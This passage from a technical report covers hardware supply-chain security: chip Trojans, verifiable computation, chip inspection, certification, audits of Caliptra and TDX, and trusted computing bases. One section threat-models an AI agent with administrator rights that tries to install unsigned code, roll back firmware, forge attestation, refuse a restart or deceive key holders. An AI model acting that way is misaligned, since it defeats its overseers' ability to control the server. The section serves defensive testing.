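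One hostile chip can still stop the group from signing by not taking part. If any two of three chips are enough to sign, the group can keep working without one of them, but two hostile chips can reveal the key. Mavroudis and colleagues chose to require every chip because one that doesn't take part is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks secrets.

Myst handled 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second, with less than 1% overhead compared with a single chip. But it can only create keys and random numbers, decrypt and sign. It best suits an update publisher, who could use it to protect a signing key from a Trojan in any one chip. As with other security processors, malware with permission to use Myst could still request signatures on malicious updates. Mavroudis and colleagues also assume that the software running on all the chips is sound.

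The machine that receives the update has an easier task, because checking a signature requires no secret. A designer could give each of three small chips from different makers its own copy of the file and wire the boot storage so that it can be written only when all three approve. A bad update would then be installed only if all three chips were compromised. The circuit that combines their answers must be trustworthy, but it can be simple enough to build from a few separate transistors. It must also ensure that the storage receives the same file that the chips checked.

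For general computing, several complete processors can run the same program and compare results. Mavroudis and colleagues cite the Boeing 777's flight computer, which takes a majority vote among three processors. Using several processors multiplies hardware and energy costs. It also requires that the makers don't collude, which is harder to ensure because few factories make fast chips. TSMC, for example, makes the leading chips for both AMD and Nvidia, so buying one from each would not protect against a corrupt foundry.

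### Making a fast chip prove its answers

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes Zebra, a system that divides work between a fast ASIC (a chip built for one particular task) from an untrusted foundry and a slow one from a trusted foundry. The fast chip computes an answer and then proves to the slow chip that the answer is correct. The slow chip checks the proof with less work than it would need to compute the answer itself.

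The method relies on a property of polynomials, expressions such as *t³ + 2t + 5*. Two different polynomials of degree 3 have the same value at no more than three points. Suppose the fast chip gives the wrong polynomial, and the slow chip compares it with the right one at a random point from 0 to 96, using remainders after division by 97. The slow chip misses the error with probability at most 3/97. Using a very large prime number instead of 97 brings that probability close to zero.

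Zebra treats a computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The fast chip first makes a claim about the output. The slow chip responds with random numbers, and the exchange turns that claim into one about the layer before, then the layer before that, until it reaches the input. The slow chip already knows the input, so it can check the last claim directly. Let *d* be the number of layers, *G* the number of operations in each, *|y|* the number of output values and *p* the prime. The chance that the slow chip accepts a wrong answer is less than

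*(log₂ |y| + 5d log₂ G) / p,*

with the logarithms rounded up. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations, 16,384 outputs and a prime near 2⁶¹, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The slow, trusted chip's work grows roughly with *d × log G*, plus the size of the input and output, instead of *d × G*. But the fast chip has to do far more work than the computation requires. In Wahby and colleagues' models and simulations, using both chips was more efficient than doing everything on the trusted chip only when the fast chip's manufacturing technology was more than a decade ahead and the computation involved tens of thousands of suitable operations.

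One such task is the number theoretic transform, which is used in signal processing and some cryptography. Zebra matched the trusted chip alone at 1,024 points and was two to three times better for larger transforms. It was also about twice as good at performing several hundred elliptic-curve multiplications at once, an operation used in many digital signatures. It still used orders of magnitude more resources than an untrusted chip running the same task without a proof.

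The slow chip also needs data prepared in advance by a trusted computer, which the operator must receive on a hard drive from time to time. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, a 2017 follow-up by members of the same team, listed by CPS-VO, acknowledges that the original cost calculations left out this preparation.

Zebra is poorly suited to ordinary programs, which constantly compare values and look up addresses in memory. Checking updates doesn't require Zebra, because a machine has to verify only a few signatures at a time. A trusted chip made with old technology can do that directly, even if it takes several seconds.

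### Looking inside the chip

Ordinary factory tests check for manufacturing faults, not for circuits that stay inactive until they receive a secret signal. Laboratories can also compare a chip's power use with that of a chip known to be sound. Becker and colleagues point out that this comparison typically misses a Trojan more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip's whole design. They also note that someone must first establish that the reference chip is sound.

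The most direct method is to remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout sent to the foundry. Puschner and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and the other tried to find them in images of the chips. The second team found 37, and the three it missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip. There were about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit elements, few enough for people to examine individually.

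That is a good result for chips of this kind, such as simple security processors. But the misses suggest that the method gets harder as transistors shrink, and those in leading processors are much smaller. The test also used changes to the layout, so it doesn't show how well the method finds altered dopants. Becker and colleagues considered it impractical to search a large chip for altered dopants, but Yang and colleagues write that removing every layer and imaging the whole chip can reveal them.

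The inspection destroys the chip, so the owner can examine only samples. King and colleagues cite costs of up to $250,000 and a week's work for one chip, although those figures date from 2000. If the foundry altered every chip, one sample is enough. If it altered only 1% of them, inspecting 100 chips still misses the Trojan with probability

*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.*

And if somebody slips a few altered chips into one customer's delivery, samples from the factory are no use at all.

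In 2023, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang published IRIS, a method of inspecting a chip that leaves it working, so the owner can use the same chip that was inspected. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a modified camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip if the packaging leaves that side exposed. The method does not need an expensive laboratory.

Infrared light can't show details much smaller than a micrometre, and the transistors in modern chips are far smaller than that. IRIS can therefore reveal a missing or added block of memory or logic, but not a dopant change. A2's trigger circuit, which measures about 6.4 by 2 micrometres, would be only a small blur in the image. IRIS would be more effective on a processor designed so that any useful Trojan had to be large, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

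### Whether open designs solve the problem

Some people hope that open hardware will make chips trustworthy, and they often mention RISC-V. RISC-V is a public instruction set, which defines what each instruction does but not the circuits that carry it out, so a company can sell a RISC-V processor with an entirely secret design. Other projects, such as OpenTitan, publish their circuit designs.

A public design helps against Trojans added by the designer. Anyone can look for code like the 117 lines that King and colleagues added, although reviewers may overlook it, as they overlooked the XZ backdoor. Independent laboratories could also compare their images with a public layout. But foundries usually keep the details of their basic circuit elements confidential, so even an open project may be unable to publish its final layout.

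An open design doesn't prevent the foundry from making a chip that differs from it. Leon3 and OR1200, the processors that researchers altered in the King and A2 demonstrations, both had open-source designs. Yang and colleagues note that a public specification makes the attack easier, because the attacker has less to work out about the chip.

Reproducible builds largely solve the problem of checking that a compiled program matches its source code, because people can compare hashes, but a chip has no hash to compare. Attestation doesn't help either, because a compromised chip could report false information about its own circuits.

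Huang's Baochip-1x combines some of these ideas. It is a small 22-nanometre RISC-V chip whose packaging allows infrared inspection. Most of its digital design is public, but some parts, including analog circuits, are still closed. Huang's earlier handheld computer, Precursor, runs its processor on an FPGA instead. The FPGA's maker can't know in advance which part of the chip will hold the privilege bit or a key, so it is much harder to plant a Trojan like A2. Using an FPGA also makes the processor slower. It runs at only about 100 MHz, which is slow for a main processor but acceptable for an update checker.

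### Server processors and AI accelerators

| Response | Cost | Speed | Workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustGuard | One extra chip, changes to the processor and 41% more energy | About 15% slower in simulation | Signed programs on a single processor core |
| Myst | Several chips for each key | Less than 1% overhead compared with one of its chips | Creating keys and random numbers, decrypting and signing |
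| Verifiable ASICs | Two custom chips, a trusted foundry and prepared data | Up to two or three times better than the trusted chip alone | Large, regular calculations made of additions and multiplications |
| Destructive inspection | A laboratory, and the loss of every chip examined | No slowdown | Any, if the layout is available |

None of these methods can yet secure a complete server processor. TrustGuard comes closest because it handles ordinary programs, but Zhang and colleagues tested only a single core and left out direct memory access. At 16 gigabytes per second for each core, a 64-core processor would have to send its Sentries 1,024 gigabytes per second. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider one Sentry per core infeasible unless the Sentries are on the same piece of silicon as the processor, where the same foundry could alter them.

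They suggest checking less. Many answers are easier to check than to find, so the untrusted cores could find the answer while a short program checks it on one core, and the Sentry would monitor only that program. This could work for AI accelerators, which spend much of their time multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. To check whether *A × B = C*, a program can use a method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. It picks a random column, *r*, of zeros and ones and tests whether

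*A × (B × r) = C × r.*

A wrong *C* passes one such test with probability at most one half, and passes 20 tests with probability below one in a million. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, 20 tests take less than 1% of the arithmetic in the full multiplication. But the checker must read all three matrices, which means moving a lot of data. AI accelerators also round their results, so the test has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker might hide harmful changes within that tolerance.

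A designer who distrusts the main processor can protect software installation even though no one can yet verify everything the processor does. Signature checks and version counters fit on small, slow chips that laboratories can inspect and several independent factories can make. If those chips control boot storage, a Trojan in the main processor can't install anything permanently, although it can still run the attacker's code in memory.

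## Testing whether a finished design keeps its promises

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run one of its servers. The agent has administrator rights, so anyone testing the server should assume that the agent controls the operating system completely. The server has four defences:

- A boot chip sits between the main processor and the boot flash. It checks firmware and updates, and it holds the version counter, the attestation key and a reset timer.
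- A storage gate lets only the boot chip write to the system drive.
- Five organisations each hold an update key, and the boot chip requires signatures from any three of them.
- A verifier on another network, where the agent has no account, checks the server's reports. It then releases keys, network access and the signed tickets that postpone a reset.

Someone deciding whether to accept this server can start by taking the agent's role, logging in with full rights and trying each change in the table.

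| The agent's attempt | What should stop it | What the tester should see | Damage still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an unsigned program on the system drive | Storage gate | The write fails, and another machine reading the drive finds no change | The agent can run the program from memory until the next restart |
| Install an old, validly signed version | Version counter in the boot chip | The boot chip refuses the file, and the counter keeps its value | The agent can withhold newer versions |
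| Alter the boot firmware | Boot chip | An external reader clipped to the flash finds the approved image | The agent may alter firmware in drives and network cards |
| Add a new update key | Boot chip, which accepts no such command from the main processor | A file signed with the new key fails, before and after a restart | The agent can try to deceive the people who may change the keys |
| Send a false report of the server's state | Verifier, which checks the boot chip's signature | The verifier rejects the report, and the server's access expires | If the agent takes over the kernel after start-up, the server still produces a good report |
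| Refuse to restart | Reset timer | The server resets on time, even with the operating system frozen and the network cable out | The agent keeps control until the deadline |
| Deliver a malicious update from one corrupt publisher | Three-of-five rule | The boot chip refuses the file with one or two valid signatures, and with one signature repeated three times | Three signers who rely on the same build system may all approve it |

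A server that refused everything would pass most of these tests, so the tester also has to install a genuine update and see it work. The tester should repeat all the attempts in the server's other states, such as recovery mode, waking from sleep and restarting after a power cut during an update.

The tests should use a delivered server, because even a server with a sound design can leave the factory with the wrong settings. The CHIPS Alliance documentation for Caliptra, the open security block for data-centre chips, lists fuses that store the minimum firmware version and a single fuse that turns off the version check. If the factory burned that single fuse by mistake, the chip would accept old firmware.

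Passing the tests is limited evidence. Suppose the boot chip refuses all 1,000 randomly damaged update files in a test. If it accepted a share *p* of such files, the chance of this result would be *(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The tester can be fairly confident that the chip accepts fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such files. But attackers don't choose files at random. Exploiting the debugging flaw in Intel's TDX required an interruption at the right moment followed by a call with one deliberately invalid value, and random tests would be unlikely to produce that combination.

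### What each kind of assurance can show

A *formal proof* covers every possible input, including those a tester would never try, but it proves only the specified property, under stated assumptions. The proofs for the seL4 microkernel, for example, leave out start-up. The proof about Arm's Morello processor assumes that no external debugger is active, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, so someone has to check separately that the debugging port on the delivered chip is closed.

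The Morello team also generated tests automatically from the specification used in the proof. This took another 17 person-months and exposed bugs in the specification, in implementations and in the team's tools, though none that weakened the protection. A buyer should ask for both a proof and tests, because a proof about a design doesn't show that the product matches it.

In an *independent code audit*, outsiders read the source code and look for mistakes. They can find errors that nobody thought to rule out with a proof, but they have limited time and can examine only what the maker gives them. The server maker Oxide (2021) found by chance an undocumented part of a root-of-trust chip that could undermine secure boot. Oxide believes that somebody would have noticed it much earlier if the chip's read-only code had been public.

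*Penetration testers* attack the working product to find out whether a suspected flaw can be exploited. For their review of TDX, Swidowski and colleagues built a toolkit that could call the module's functions on a real server, and used it to demonstrate the debugging flaw. They also published attacks that failed, including one that required a 64-bit counter to run through all its values, which they estimated would take about 2,285 years. Buyers can use lists of failed attacks to see where the testers looked.

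*Certification* means that an accredited laboratory has compared a product with a published standard. FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian standard, covers components that encrypt, sign or store keys. The laboratory checks that the component uses approved algorithms correctly, tests itself and protects its keys. The higher of the standard's four levels require more resistance to physical tampering. A certificate would be good evidence about the boot chip's cryptography, but it wouldn't show whether the agent can get around the storage gate.

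OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an encryption error in Caliptra's firmware. Under certain settings, an attacker could change the first part of an encrypted message without invalidating the tag meant to reveal changes. Algorithm tests can catch this kind of error if they cover the right combination of settings. The CHIPS Alliance (2025) plans to support FIPS 140-3 for the software that accompanies Caliptra.

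Common Criteria is an international scheme that covers many more kinds of product. The maker writes a *security target*, which lists the threats, the product's claims and the assumptions behind them, and the laboratory examines the product against it. The assurance levels, from 1 to 7, indicate how thoroughly the laboratory looked, not how strong the product is. The buyer should read the assumptions first. The standard US profile for general-purpose operating systems includes the assumption that the administrator is not hostile, so the buyer would learn almost nothing from a certificate based on it about a server whose administrator is the AI agent.

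Certified products can also have serious flaws. In 2017, researchers showed that attackers could work out private keys created with a widely used library from the chip maker Infineon. Chips containing the library were certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

### What published reviews have found

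Google has reviewed security firmware from AMD and Intel. Forshaw (2022) describes the AMD review, which covered the security processor in third-generation EPYC server chips. Google's engineers had the processor's source code and production samples, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort*. Google Project Zero (2023) announced the results for Intel's TDX 1.0, and Swidowski and colleagues reviewed version 1.5 two years later. Microsoft and Intel did a separate review of version 1.5.

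The security company NCC Group examined Caliptra's read-only code and firmware in the main published audit, *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023). AMD's February 2026 list of flaws (AMD, 2026) combines results from internal and outside audits.

| What the reviewers examined | Effort or access | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's security processor (Tom's Hardware) | Source code and production chips | 19 vulnerabilities |
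| TDX 1.0 (Google Project Zero) | Source code before release | 10 vulnerabilities |
| Caliptra (Kisliakov and colleagues) | 30 person-days | 26 findings: 2 high, 5 medium, 6 low and 13 for information only |
| TDX 1.5 (Microsoft and Intel) | Joint review with the maker | At least 6 vulnerabilities |
| TDX 1.5 (Swidowski and colleagues) | Source code and a live server, over two quarters of 2025 | 5 vulnerabilities, one of them high |
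| AMD server processors (AMD) | Internal and outside audits | About 20 vulnerabilities, the worst rated 8.7 out of 10 |

Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* adds that Google's 2025 review flagged another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements.

Every team that looked found flaws, so a buyer should be suspicious of a security component with no published flaws. Makers find many of the published flaws themselves. By Intel's count, Intel and AMD found 146 of the 183 flaws disclosed from 2023 to 2025 in two kinds of their security firmware.

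The limits of each review matter as much as its results. Swidowski and colleagues excluded attacks that rely on observing a virtual machine's memory accesses. They also had no source code for MCHECK, which verifies the platform's configuration. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors except in sections marked "unsafe". Kisliakov and colleagues didn't have time to check all of the hundreds of unsafe sections, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach.

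Two independent audits of the same code allow a rough estimate of what remains. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of

*12 × 10 / 6 = 20.*

The teams found 16 different flaws between them, which leaves about four undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

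The buyer may not see the whole audit. IOActive (2026), which performs reviews under the Open Compute Project's security programme, gives its client a confidential report and writes a short, signed version for publication. A large buyer should ask for the full report and for evidence that someone retested the fixes, as NCC Group did for Caliptra.

### Audits with AI

Swidowski and colleagues used Google's Gemini to search TDX for speculative leaks. They gave it 97 functions, one at a time, with the relevant code and documentation. The search took about five hours and produced some 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates, and many others described harmless code. After three days of checking, 16 were left:

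- Intel had already fixed nine.
- Five were new, and they led to three of the review's five official vulnerabilities.
- Two could not be exploited on current processors.

Only about one report in 40 described a new problem, but finding three vulnerabilities justified a few days' work. Gemini did less well on ordinary memory errors, where it sometimes missed a check on the line before the supposed bug. Having a fresh session assess each report helped, because the session that had written a report tended to confirm it. A conventional analysis tool did worse on the same code, since all the memory errors it flagged were false alarms.

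These results came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't take in all the code at once. Attackers can now use much better models on the same public code, so a buyer should ask the maker to repeat such searches with current models.

Raw totals from automated tools need the same checking. Caspia Technologies (2026) announced that its AI-assisted tool had found 10 critical items and more than 50 high-priority ones in Caliptra's hardware design, which has over 300,000 lines. The press release advertises the tool, explains only one type of problem and doesn't give the number of items that Caliptra's developers confirmed. The items are leads to investigate until the developers confirm them.

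### Errors that keep coming back

Most of the serious flaws these reviews found are logic errors. In the review of TDX 1.0, only two were memory errors, according to SecurityWeek. Kisliakov and colleagues found one minor memory error in Caliptra and praised the choice of Rust, but both high-severity findings were errors Rust doesn't prevent. Swidowski and colleagues still recommend a memory-safe language for TDX, because it would have prevented several of the flaws they found.

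The most persistent error is to check one thing and then use another. In 2023 Kisliakov and colleagues showed that another part of the chip could interfere with Caliptra's hashing circuit, so that Caliptra verified a clean firmware image and loaded a malicious one. The developers fixed this, but OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the newer version 2.1. An attacker who controls a companion microcontroller can change firmware after Caliptra verifies it but before it is loaded. Attestation then reports the hash of the clean version, so a verifier would accept the machine. The flaw is in read-only code, which nobody can patch in a finished chip. To test for such errors, the tester submits a genuine update and tries to overwrite it at many moments during the check.

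Designers also leave *debugging ports* open, or make them too easy to unlock. The worst-rated flaw on AMD's February list could let a privileged attacker switch on a debugging interface inside the chip. AMD plans no fix for two older generations, arguing that an attacker would gain nothing beyond the access the attack already requires. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes a flaw in Caliptra that let a signed permission to debug one chip work on others. The tester should try to connect a debugger to the delivered server, then try again with a permission issued for a different server.

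*Recovery and restart modes* often have weaker checks than a normal start, because designers use and test them less. Kisliakov and colleagues warned about Caliptra's "warm" reset, which restarts the processor without clearing all its memory. This reset made some locked values writable again, and a hostile part of the chip could trigger it during an update. The 2026 flaw in Caliptra's read-only code was also in a reset path. A tester can cut the power or force a reset at each step of an update, then repeat the seven attacks.

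Another common error is a *policy that the main processor can edit*. AMD's February list includes one flaw that let a hypervisor reconfigure the filter on direct memory access, and another that let a privileged attacker change a lock bit and install older firmware. AMD (2026) describes a missing lock in its May list that could let a local administrator run code on the security processor. On the example server, that administrator is the AI agent. The designer should list every setting that affects a security decision, and the tester should try to change each one from the operating system.

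Finally, several checks may *depend on one key*. If the same company key signs the boot chip's firmware, the storage gate's firmware and the verifier's list of approved software, a thief who has that key defeats all three checks, just as an attacker in a shared build system gets past several signers. The buyer should list the keys, people, computers and AI models that each check relies on, and look for any that appear more than once.

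### Counting the trusted computing base

The design is meant to rely on fewer components, and a buyer can check whether it does by counting the ones it relies on. The buyer first states one precise guarantee, then asks for each component whether an attacker who controlled only that component could break the guarantee. If so, the component belongs to the trusted computing base.

Two guarantees for the example server are that the boot flash and system drive *store* only approved software, and that the main processor *runs* only approved software. Suppose the kernel and its drivers have 30 million lines of code, the start-up firmware has 1 million, the boot chip's software has 30,000 and the storage gate's has 3,000.

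| Component | Ordinary server, either guarantee | Example server, stored software | Example server, running software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and drivers | Trusted | Not trusted | Trusted |
| AI agent | Trusted | Not trusted | Trusted |
| Start-up firmware | Trusted | Not trusted | Trusted |
| Main processor | Trusted | Not trusted | Trusted |
| Boot chip | Absent | Trusted | Trusted |
| Storage gate | Absent | Trusted | Trusted |
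| Lines of code, without the agent | 31,000,000 | 33,000 | 31,033,000 |

The new design removes 99.9% of the code that has to be correct to protect stored software, but for running software it adds 33,000 lines and removes none, because the agent can still load code into memory. A supplier who quotes only the smaller code size leaves out that it applies only to stored software. If a hypervisor checked executable memory, the kernel would no longer have to be correct to protect running kernel code. The main processor still would, unless something like TrustGuard checked its results.

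Besides lines of code, the buyer should count the people, keys and build systems behind the updates. The code that reads data from the main processor should be counted separately, because it has to withstand deliberate attack. If that code makes up 5,000 of the 33,000 lines, the typical bug rate that Nasahl and colleagues cite suggests it contains between 5 and 125 bugs, so an audit should start there.

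A component can still need to be trusted even after a designer appears to have removed that need. When Kisliakov and colleagues audited Caliptra, another part of the chip had to load Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra verified the firmware but could not reliably measure the part that loaded it, so that part also had to be trustworthy. The auditors recommended letting Caliptra load its own firmware from flash.

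The count can also grow after purchase. Version 1.5 of TDX added support for moving virtual machines between servers, and a customer who never uses that feature still depends on its code. Swidowski and colleagues recommend switches that turn off unused features for a whole server and whose settings appear in its attestation reports. Without such switches, the buyer has to repeat the count and the tests whenever a firmware update adds a feature.
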